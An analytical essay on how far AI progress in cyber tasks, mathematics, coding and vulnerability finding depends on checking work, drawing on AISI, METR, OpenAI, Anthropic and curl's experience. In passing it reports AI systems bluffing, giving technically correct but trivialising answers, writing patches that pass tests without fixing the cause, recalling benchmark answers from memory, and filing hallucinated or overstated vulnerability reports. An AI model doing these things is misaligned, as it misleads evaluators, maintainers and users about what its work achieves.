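AISI had already reported in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that larger token budgets improve models' results on cybersecurity tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular each gave older and newer models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain took more tokens than the last.

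A larger budget is not always better value. AISI divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high with a small budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a dead end. The rise partly reflects poor checking, since an agent that recognised a dead end would abandon it.

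The most demanding of the institute's tests in these studies was The Last Ones, a cyber range that Folkerts and colleagues described earlier in 2026. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agents learned whether they had completed the whole task but not whether each step had succeeded, so they had to judge their progress from how the systems responded. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, three of five models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped progressing early, and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

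The July study also estimated models' 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes 80% of the time. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the study estimated a horizon for the best models of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months, and adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend. The 4.7-month estimate came from tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million, the trend is about 60% steeper for models released over the year to July 2026.

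Longer tasks need more tokens, so the jump from 2 to 14 hours doesn't measure the value of extra thinking or checking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs rise: models may be taking on bigger jobs, which would also cost more for a human, or using more compute on a job of the same size. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks before any agent could finish them, however well it checks its work. The token total also doesn't show how many tokens went into checking rather than doing the work.

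### Why some curves stay flat

AISI explains the differences between benchmarks by arguing that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. The main example of little benefit is HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual budget of about 16,000 tokens, and raising it to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average.

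Medical questions may also depend mostly on knowledge, which a model can't gain by thinking for longer. McFadyen and colleagues name this as one possible cause of the flat curve, along with limits in the grading and their own set-up. The knowledge explanation fits Song and colleagues' earlier finding that filtering a model's answers to factual questions by its own judgements added less than a point.

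The other benchmarks don't fit the checking explanation neatly. On Humanity's Last Exam the models also had no tools, yet going from the usual budget to the maximum added 8.3 points even without feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro they could run code freely, but the extra budget added only 0.3 points, the same as on HealthBench. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro is already very large, so the gains from checking may have come earlier. Many exam questions may involve reasoning that a model can check without tools, but then the explanation predicts very little until someone says in advance which tasks are checkable.

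On HealthBench, ten separate runs raised success from 50.1% to 78.4%, which should not have happened if the models simply lacked the facts. But noisy grading may account for part of that rise. A small language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. Such errors don't cancel out when only the best of several scores counts, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because they are as often too low as too high. With the study's pass mark of 0.38 and normally distributed errors with that standard deviation, an answer that deserves 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The errors in the study tended to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but we still can't tell from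 HealthBench which of the two explanations is right.

A better test would use the same questions with and without a way to check answers. If access to a medical database made the HealthBench curve rise, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the added knowledge or the ability to check. The effect of checking is easier to isolate in code, because researchers could let an agent write a program but not run it.

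### What fixed budgets hide from risk thresholds

AI companies and governments increasingly tie safety measures to thresholds, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. An evaluator who stops too early may report that a model is below a threshold it would cross with more tokens. AISI gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An attacker could afford the larger budget. In AISI's tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and many repeats, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

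McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program or putting a proof through a proof checker. Attackers can usually see whether an attack worked, so for cybersecurity, success with feedback is probably a better guide to risk than success without it, even though it reveals less about self-verification.

The evaluation group METR (2026) argues that a score at a fixed level of spending is not a good enough measure if performance is still rising at that level. It suggests reporting how much performance improves with each further increase in spending. This would also show when two models with the same score differ in how much they could still gain.

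Some laws regulate models by the amount of compute used to train them instead of by tests of their capabilities. The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a Californian law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model below the threshold may perform like one above it if it can make up for less training by thinking for longer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more test-time compute to match one trained with 10²⁷.

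That would be far too expensive for every user of a popular product, but somebody with a few important tasks could afford it. Ord expects the effect to be strongest where solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. He adds that current methods often reach a point where extra compute no longer helps, and that the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. He therefore doesn't think regulators should abandon training thresholds.

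MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds similar limits in published results. In every period it examined, performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 25 times as much test-time compute, close to the factor of 22 that Ord's example implies. Substituting test-time compute for training worked less well on harder and longer tasks, where larger models gained more from each token. These tasks matter most for dangerous capabilities, so a small model with a huge token budget may be less of a threat than the average figures suggest.

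Ord proposes instead basing thresholds more on tested capabilities, assuming a large test-time budget. Evaluators would then need to know how large that budget must be. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve new tasks. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, success was still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens.

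## Mathematics and code as test cases

Mathematics and programming each have tasks with a nearly perfect external check and similar tasks without one. A computer can confirm a proof written in a formal language, but a person has to check one written in ordinary English. In programming, a test suite can show that the code works, while the project's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept it. Comparing the two kinds of task within each field gives some idea of how much recent progress depends on checking.

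### Proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Each solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several solutions in parallel and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the competition's coordinators graded these proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs.

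DeepMind had won silver a year earlier, with 28 points, using systems that wrote proofs in formal languages. Experts first had to translate the problems into those languages, and the computation took two to three days. DeepMind's score rose after it stopped using a formal language, which had allowed near-perfect checking of proofs. Checking during training may still have mattered a great deal, as it did for DeepSeekMath-V2, but a model evidently didn't need an external check while writing the answer.

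In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) also solved five of the six problems, using models that anyone could buy access to. In their loop, a model writes a solution and tries to improve it. The same model, prompted to act as a strict grader, then lists errors and gaps, which it uses to revise the proof when prompted as the solver again. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks.

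Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five problems this way. Without the loop, they had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% in MathArena's evaluation, even though each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked its own best one. Since that baseline already included some self-verification, the gain must have come from some mixture of better criticism, revision, stricter prompts and extra compute. Compute probably mattered, because Gemini almost always used up its thinking allowance on the first attempt, and the second step gave it another. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier rarely missed critical errors, but they didn't measure the rate.

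### Aletheia and research problems

Competition problems have short solutions that rely on school mathematics. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, applies a similar loop to research mathematics. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on the same Gemini model: a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The verifier can accept a proof, send it to the reviser for small repairs, or send the problem back to the generator to start over.

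The design came from the observation that when the researchers separated a finished answer from the reasoning that produced it, the model found flaws it had missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

Aletheia can also decline to answer, so we can see how often its accepted answers were right:

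| Problems | Answers returned | How often these were right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-style problems (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 29 | 96% |
| Doctoral-level exercises (FutureMath Basic) | Fewer than 60% | Over 82% |
| Ten research lemmas (FirstProof), two runs | 12 of a possible 20 | 9 of 12 |
| 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, listed as open | 212 | 31.5% of the 200 that experts could grade |

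The last row looks like a collapse in checking, but it may mostly reflect how hard the problems were. Aletheia returned a flawed answer to 137 of the 637 Erdős problems for which it had no confirmed correct answer, or about one in five. The same rate would hardly show up on the olympiad problems, because Aletheia solved nearly all of them. When right answers are rare, even a fairly good verifier accepts more wrong ones than right ones. (The Erdős run also used an older and weaker base model.)

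Of the 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems, only 13 addressed the problem as Erdős meant it. The other 50 relied on an interpretation that often made the problem trivial.

Feng and colleagues also tried Gemini Deep Think on the same base model, but without Aletheia's loop. It solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had properly solved, using about twice as much compute. Given the prompts behind five research papers, it essentially succeeded on three, using about as much compute as Aletheia.

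This comes closest to testing the verifier's value, but it removes the whole loop, not just the verifier. It also favours Aletheia by using problems chosen because Aletheia had solved them, and a second run might have missed some of them too. On FirstProof, where the two runs used different base models, only three of the six answered problems were solved correctly in both. Still, the model could find most of the 13 arguments without the loop, so the loop probably did more to improve reliability than to extend the range of problems the model could solve.

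The January 2026 version of Deep Think needed roughly a hundredth of the compute that the July 2025 version needed to reach the same score on olympiad-style problems. That gain came without Aletheia's separate verifier, though the newer model may also have been checking its work better as it went.

A strict verifier can also reject correct proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking agent that failed in three runs to validate a correct proof by Aletheia, because it stalled on conventions that mathematicians leave unstated. When the researchers supplied one missing assumption and a sketch of the solution, the agent withdrew its mistaken objection.

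### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in it, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how. Lean's false-positive rate is therefore practically zero.

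Lean can't check an ordinary proof until someone translates it into Lean and spells out every step, so a correct idea fails the check until its proof is complete. This translation is a separate and often large job. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas writes and reviews a proof in English, then a second agent, Archon, translates it into Lean and fills the gaps. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similar split, in which Gemini found a proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. A model that gets better at translation gets more use out of the checker, even if it is no better at judging proofs.

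Some answers need much less translation. In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. He had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5. It was an explicit formula, and Liu reports that Isabelle, another proof checker, confirmed it within a day.

Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people intended. It would have accepted Aletheia's 50 trivial answers if someone had formalised the questions in the same unintended way. A human has to read the statement and its definitions, although this is far less work than reading the proof.

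### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 of them first solved a related problem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas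 between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, used some 130 billion tokens, and reached its argument 88 hours after the launch.

Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents had settled on a correct argument before Lean confirmed it, which suggests they were good at telling promising routes from bad ones. But OpenAI doesn't report how many wrong arguments the agents dropped or how they recognised them. People also made some of the important judgements, such as which problem should get more agents. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and it denies an allegation, reported by Scientific American, that it knew which method a rival team was using. Any such hint would have made the search easier.

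A significantly more capable model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra translated it. This fits the idea that confirming an argument is easier than finding it, but it isn't a fair test because OpenAI doesn't report whether GPT-6 Astra could have found the proof with the same resources.

Suppose that 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. Submitting one agent's work at random would succeed 0.01% of the time. With a perfect checker, the chance of success is 63%. If an older model's agents each had a one in a million chance, the same checker would give them only a 1% chance of success. The checker is essential in both cases, but the whole improvement from 1% to 63% comes from the agents. OpenAI's agents shared their work, so these figures don't describe the real search, but the same reasoning applies. Lean, which checks finished proofs, already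 existed when older models were failing at such problems, so newer models must be succeeding because they are more likely to produce a correct proof.

This counts against the strong version of the claim, though self-verification could still play a large role in the search. Liu points out that in research it is hard to tell whether a partial result means anything, and that one wrong lemma wastes all the work built on it. Better judgement of partial results and lemmas would make a correct proof more likely.

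The dispute over what OpenAI had proved was about the problem as well as the proof. The official version of the problem allows an outside force, but Liu considers the forced case much easier and less interesting than the unforced one. A proof checker could not have settled which version was worth proving. Critics also questioned whether the Lean statement faithfully captured the informal problem. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the flow can break down without an outside force, though they had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

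On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, and reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Without a program to check it, a proof of this length would have been almost useless to anyone else, however good Claude was at judging its own reasoning.

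The note explains little about how Claude found the argument, so the proof provides even less evidence about self-verification than OpenAI's does. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the process, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Results without a formal check have been less reliable. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu reports that OSVerify, an agent that proposes possible errors and has a second agent validate them, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it examined. OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the internal OpenAI model that had missed these mistakes.

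In another case, three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, reviewed a number theory proof for 12 rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error. Liu helped build OSVerify and selected these examples, so they don't show how often leading models miss errors. But they suggest that strong generators can still be poor judges of research proofs, and that how a system organises its checking can matter more than which model does it.

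### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

In programming, the usual external check is a test suite, which is much weaker than a proof checker. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its change works.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

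The tasks and the changes were the same under both standards, so the gap can't come from harder problems. Some of it reflects false positives, where a change passed the tests without fixing the problem or while breaking other code. But maintainers also rejected working changes for poor style, which the tests weren't designed to measure. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to comments, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

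The tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it hadn't asked for. These problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

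OpenAI found that, for some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a hidden requirement from the software's later release notes. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

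OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark, then withdrew that recommendation too. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken ones. The UK AI Security Institute used this benchmark in its experiments with oracle feedback, so the feedback probably sometimes marked correct fixes as wrong, which is a reason to put less weight on the institute's results on this benchmark.

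The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. More than 20 open-source developers write the tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted score for correctness and design.

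Several criteria test whether a model notices what else needs checking. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent should fix both. The model has to work out for itself what a complete solution requires, because passing the obvious test isn't enough. These criteria come closer to testing self-verification than most coding benchmarks do, but the score doesn't show whether a model found the second bug by reviewing its work or by understanding the code from the start.

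Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. The gap between this score and the 80% that models reach on test-based benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of lacking a simple check, because the FrontierCode tasks are also harder. Compared with version 1.1, reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code, and there are 43% more essential criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% between the versions and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%, but these scores don't show how much of either drop came from bigger tasks and how much from stricter grading. METR's comparison, though older and smaller, is better evidence about the effect of having a simple check.

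### Cheap checks and fast progress

Progress has been very fast where work is easy to check, as verifier's law predicts. Whether it has been slower elsewhere is less certain. METR estimated that the share of code changes maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time. Progress is also easier to see where work is easy to check, and nobody keeps a comparable record of progress on work that is hard to grade. English-language proofs don't fit this pattern neatly, since models went from failing at olympiad proofs to contributing to research papers without a formal checker at the time of use.

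A clear link between how easy a task is to check and how fast models improve at it would be evidence that checking in general matters, but perhaps not that self-verification does. If models had improved mainly at judging their own finished answers, the largest gains should appear on tasks without good external checks. Fast progress on tasks that have such checks fits better with the idea that the checks helped train models to produce better answers, or let developers make use of huge numbers of attempts. However, the same training could also have taught models to catch mistakes while they work, which would raise scores on both kinds of task.

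Researchers could use loops such as Aletheia's to separate these explanations, because the generator and the verifier can be different models. They could pair a new generator with an old verifier, then an old generator with a new verifier, and have mathematicians grade the proofs. Song and colleagues swapped models in this way, using small models and short problems. No one appears to have published an equivalent test of successive leading models on research mathematics.

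## Telling real software flaws from false reports

A model can easily suggest hundreds of possible flaws in a program, but the suggestions are of little use until someone knows which are right. A model or a person has to check whether each flaw exists, matters for security and is new. A tool can often show that a flaw exists, much as a proof checker can confirm a proof. Deciding whether it matters or is new usually requires judgement, because that depends on how people use the software and what others have already found.

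### From invented crashes to real bugs

The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have kept an unusually public record of the vulnerability reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, describes one early AI-written report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for an October talk. The report named a function that doesn't exist and described a crash that never happened. Such reports became more common as their quality fell, and the developers still had to investigate them. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

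The reports then improved, starting around March, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct", but much too wordy.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes declines in false reports to models' growing skill at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic test, the share of vulnerabilities that models found rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But this score doesn't measure false alarms, so it doesn't explain why false reports became rarer.

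Models may have become better at rejecting their own bad ideas. Agents can now also run a program to check that a crash is real before they report it. About a month earlier, curl had also stopped paying for reports, so people had less reason to send in whatever a chatbot told them. Curl's experience can't show which of these mattered most.

Attackers had trouble with false findings too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, in which a skilled group of hackers used a leading model for much of its work. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, people still chose the targets, made the key decisions and routinely checked the model's output, which sometimes included hallucinated vulnerabilities. Irregular concluded that models still lacked the robustness and strategic coherence to run such a campaign alone.

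This is some of the best evidence that unreliable output once limited a dangerous use of AI, but it doesn't show that poor checking was the main limit. Irregular also lists trouble with long-term planning, keeping track of a network and recovering from dead ends. Hallucinated vulnerabilities are a failure of generation as well as checking, because a better generator would have invented fewer of them.

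### What a crash detector settles

AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, makes it hard to invent one. Carlini and colleagues focused on these errors partly because they are so easy to verify. After several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, they had not yet seen a false positive.

All 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, even though it almost never managed to write a working exploit. With a good detector, this older model could already report memory errors with near-perfect accuracy, so better self-verification can't have made these reports much more accurate. It could still have helped the newer model find more flaws by leading it to drop hopeless ideas sooner and work on better ones.

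A detector also can't reveal what a search has missed. In May 2026, the first scan of curl with Mythos Preview found one confirmed vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort followed and that a single curl release then fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one introduced 25 years earlier. All 18 were of low or medium severity, but the flaw confirmed after the first scan was clearly not the only one in curl.

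### Flaws that don't crash

In a logic flaw, the code runs normally but does something its security rules forbid, such as letting someone log in without a password. A crash detector can't catch this because the program never takes an obviously illegal step. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have their near-perfect validation for these flaws. They judge that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does, citing examples of the flaws it found.

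Some of those findings have been confirmed. Anthropic's public dashboard lists nearly a hundred entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for flaws that its models found. Roughly a quarter involve problems such as bypassed logins, faulty certificate checks and injected database commands, and most of the rest are memory errors. The models can therefore find real flaws without a crash to guide them. But a catalogue of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many false reports the models also made, and the dashboard gives only a single accuracy rate for all types of flaw. Separate rates would show how much the models' accuracy depends on the detector.

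In the May scan of curl, the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. The team classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives, because those three described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. The model seems to have analyzed the code correctly but misjudged what curl's developers promise users.

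The same report described about twenty other bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those. In this scan, the model was much better at recognising faulty code than at recognising security problems. Five findings are too few to give a meaningful error rate, and a different set-up might have done better. But Stenberg made the same complaint about AI reports in general in his October slides, where he described AI as great at finding bugs and "still weak at understanding security context".

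### What happens without human review

Anthropic normally passes its models' findings to outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw and rate its severity before anyone contacts the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service, offered since October 2026, that sends a project its reports as soon as the scan is done, without human review. This is the closest thing to a public test of skipping human review, although it has no comparison group.

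Curl joined after Anthropic found a high-severity vulnerability in it, which is rare for the project. An email on 5 November reported 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By 14 November, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter (2026), the developers had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others "just bugs".

Only 11% of the reports therefore described a real vulnerability, although nearly all identified something wrong with the code. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) reports on its dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. Security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that curl's rejections cast doubt on that rate.

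The two figures may be compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if the maintainers won't fix it because it poses no threat they need to defend against. Many of the bugs that curl did not accept as vulnerabilities could still count as true positives under that definition. Anthropic calls its true-positive rate only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable.

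The scanner's severity ratings were more useful than the word "vulnerability" in its email. It rated one of the 45 findings medium severity and the other 44 low. If Anthropic had sent curl only the findings rated high or critical, the developers would have received none, which they would have preferred. Stenberg called the severity of the findings trivial and said that curl might reconsider taking part. The model's ratings were apparently fairly accurate, but the service sent all the findings anyway.

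### Severity ratings and false positives

Anthropic can also have the model screen out real but minor flaws, as it did in the final check of its April search. How useful this filter is depends on how well the model judges severity, and three comparisons give rather different impressions of that. Carlini and colleagues reported the first in April. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its programme for finding flaws in important software, gave the second. The third is from an earlier VulnCheck analysis, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

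| Who reviewed the model's ratings | Findings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors (April) | 198 reports | Same rating in 89% of cases, within one level in 98% |
| Mostly outside security firms (May) | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 62.4% high or critical, 28.1% real but less severe, 9.4% not valid |
| The software's maintainers (September) | Findings that both had rated | The model rated 91.5% high or critical, the maintainers 51.3% |

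The April figure looks high beside the other two. In the May data, reviewers rated 31% of the valid findings lower than the model did, so exact agreement was at most 69%. In September, the maintainers must have rated at least 40% of the findings lower than the model did. The comparisons cover different findings, so they don't show that the model's judgement got worse. If the contractors saw the model's ratings before choosing their own, that could also have raised agreement in April.

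Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may be inclined to play down its flaws. Garrity suggests that the model was probably giving generic ratings, and that instructions from an expert in judging severity might make the ratings much more accurate.

The 89% agreement refers to severity ratings, so the other 11% of reports were not necessarily false. If the model rates a flaw critical and a reviewer rates it high, they still agree that the flaw is real. A model can also reach high agreement without much skill. If reviewers rated nine in ten flaws high, a model that rated every flaw high would match them 90% of the time.

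The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard doesn't give the false-positive rate either, because that rate also depends on how many wrong candidates the model rejected. Suppose a model reports 100 flaws and 94 are real. If it also rejected 894 wrong candidates, it accepted 6 of 900, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. If it rejected 14, it accepted 6 of 20, or 30%. A model that produces few wrong candidates can therefore be as accurate in its reports as one that produces many and rejects nearly all of them.

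It is hard to use the dashboard to test the claim about self-verification. VulnCheck notes that the true-positive rate rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, but either better checking or better generation could have produced that rise. The dashboard also combines findings from several Claude models, and the reviewed findings aren't a random sample because Anthropic prioritises those of high and critical severity.

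### Whether a flaw is new

Better self-verification can do little to prevent duplicate reports, because a model can't tell from a program's code whether someone else has already reported a flaw in it. The model can search public records, but maintainers often keep a vulnerability secret until they have fixed it. Stenberg also says in his slides that several people may run the same tools on the same project and send in the same findings.

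The longer a report is delayed, the more likely it is that someone else will find the same flaw. Garrity found that Anthropic's public records included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, VulnCheck found that the number of entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. It took this as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

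The duplicates seem to be bugs that Anthropic's models found more than once, rather than issues that other people already knew about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic withdraws entries that repeat an issue someone else already knew about, so those belong among the 419 withdrawn findings, along with retractions and edited entries. The large number of duplicates still shows a failure of checking, because nobody matched up the reports before adding them to the record.

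### The backlog

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside firms had reviewed about one in six. In early October, Anthropic had reported just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Within a month, the models had added almost 9,000 candidates, while people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

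Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Even at four hours each, the nearly 32,000 unreviewed candidates would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. Many are probably duplicates, and some are untested hypotheses, but the models can produce candidates much faster than people can check them.

Fixing the flaws is slow as well. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The article describes these as validated, but according to the dashboard, 3,225 of the reported findings went to maintainers without independent review.

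The number of fixes is also uncertain. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, while the ledger lists 217 for the same date, and Garrity found a similar mismatch in September. Even by the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found with Mythos Preview and fixed in their own products.

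Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches. To cope with the volume of reports, curl has since 26 October required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Over 90% of the reports curl had received in recent years were below high severity.

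Having models write the patches as well would not remove the bottleneck yet. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Across a range of instructions and set-ups, few of the patches closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else. Some passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. A person therefore has to check the patch as well as the report, though models may find simpler flaws easier to fix.

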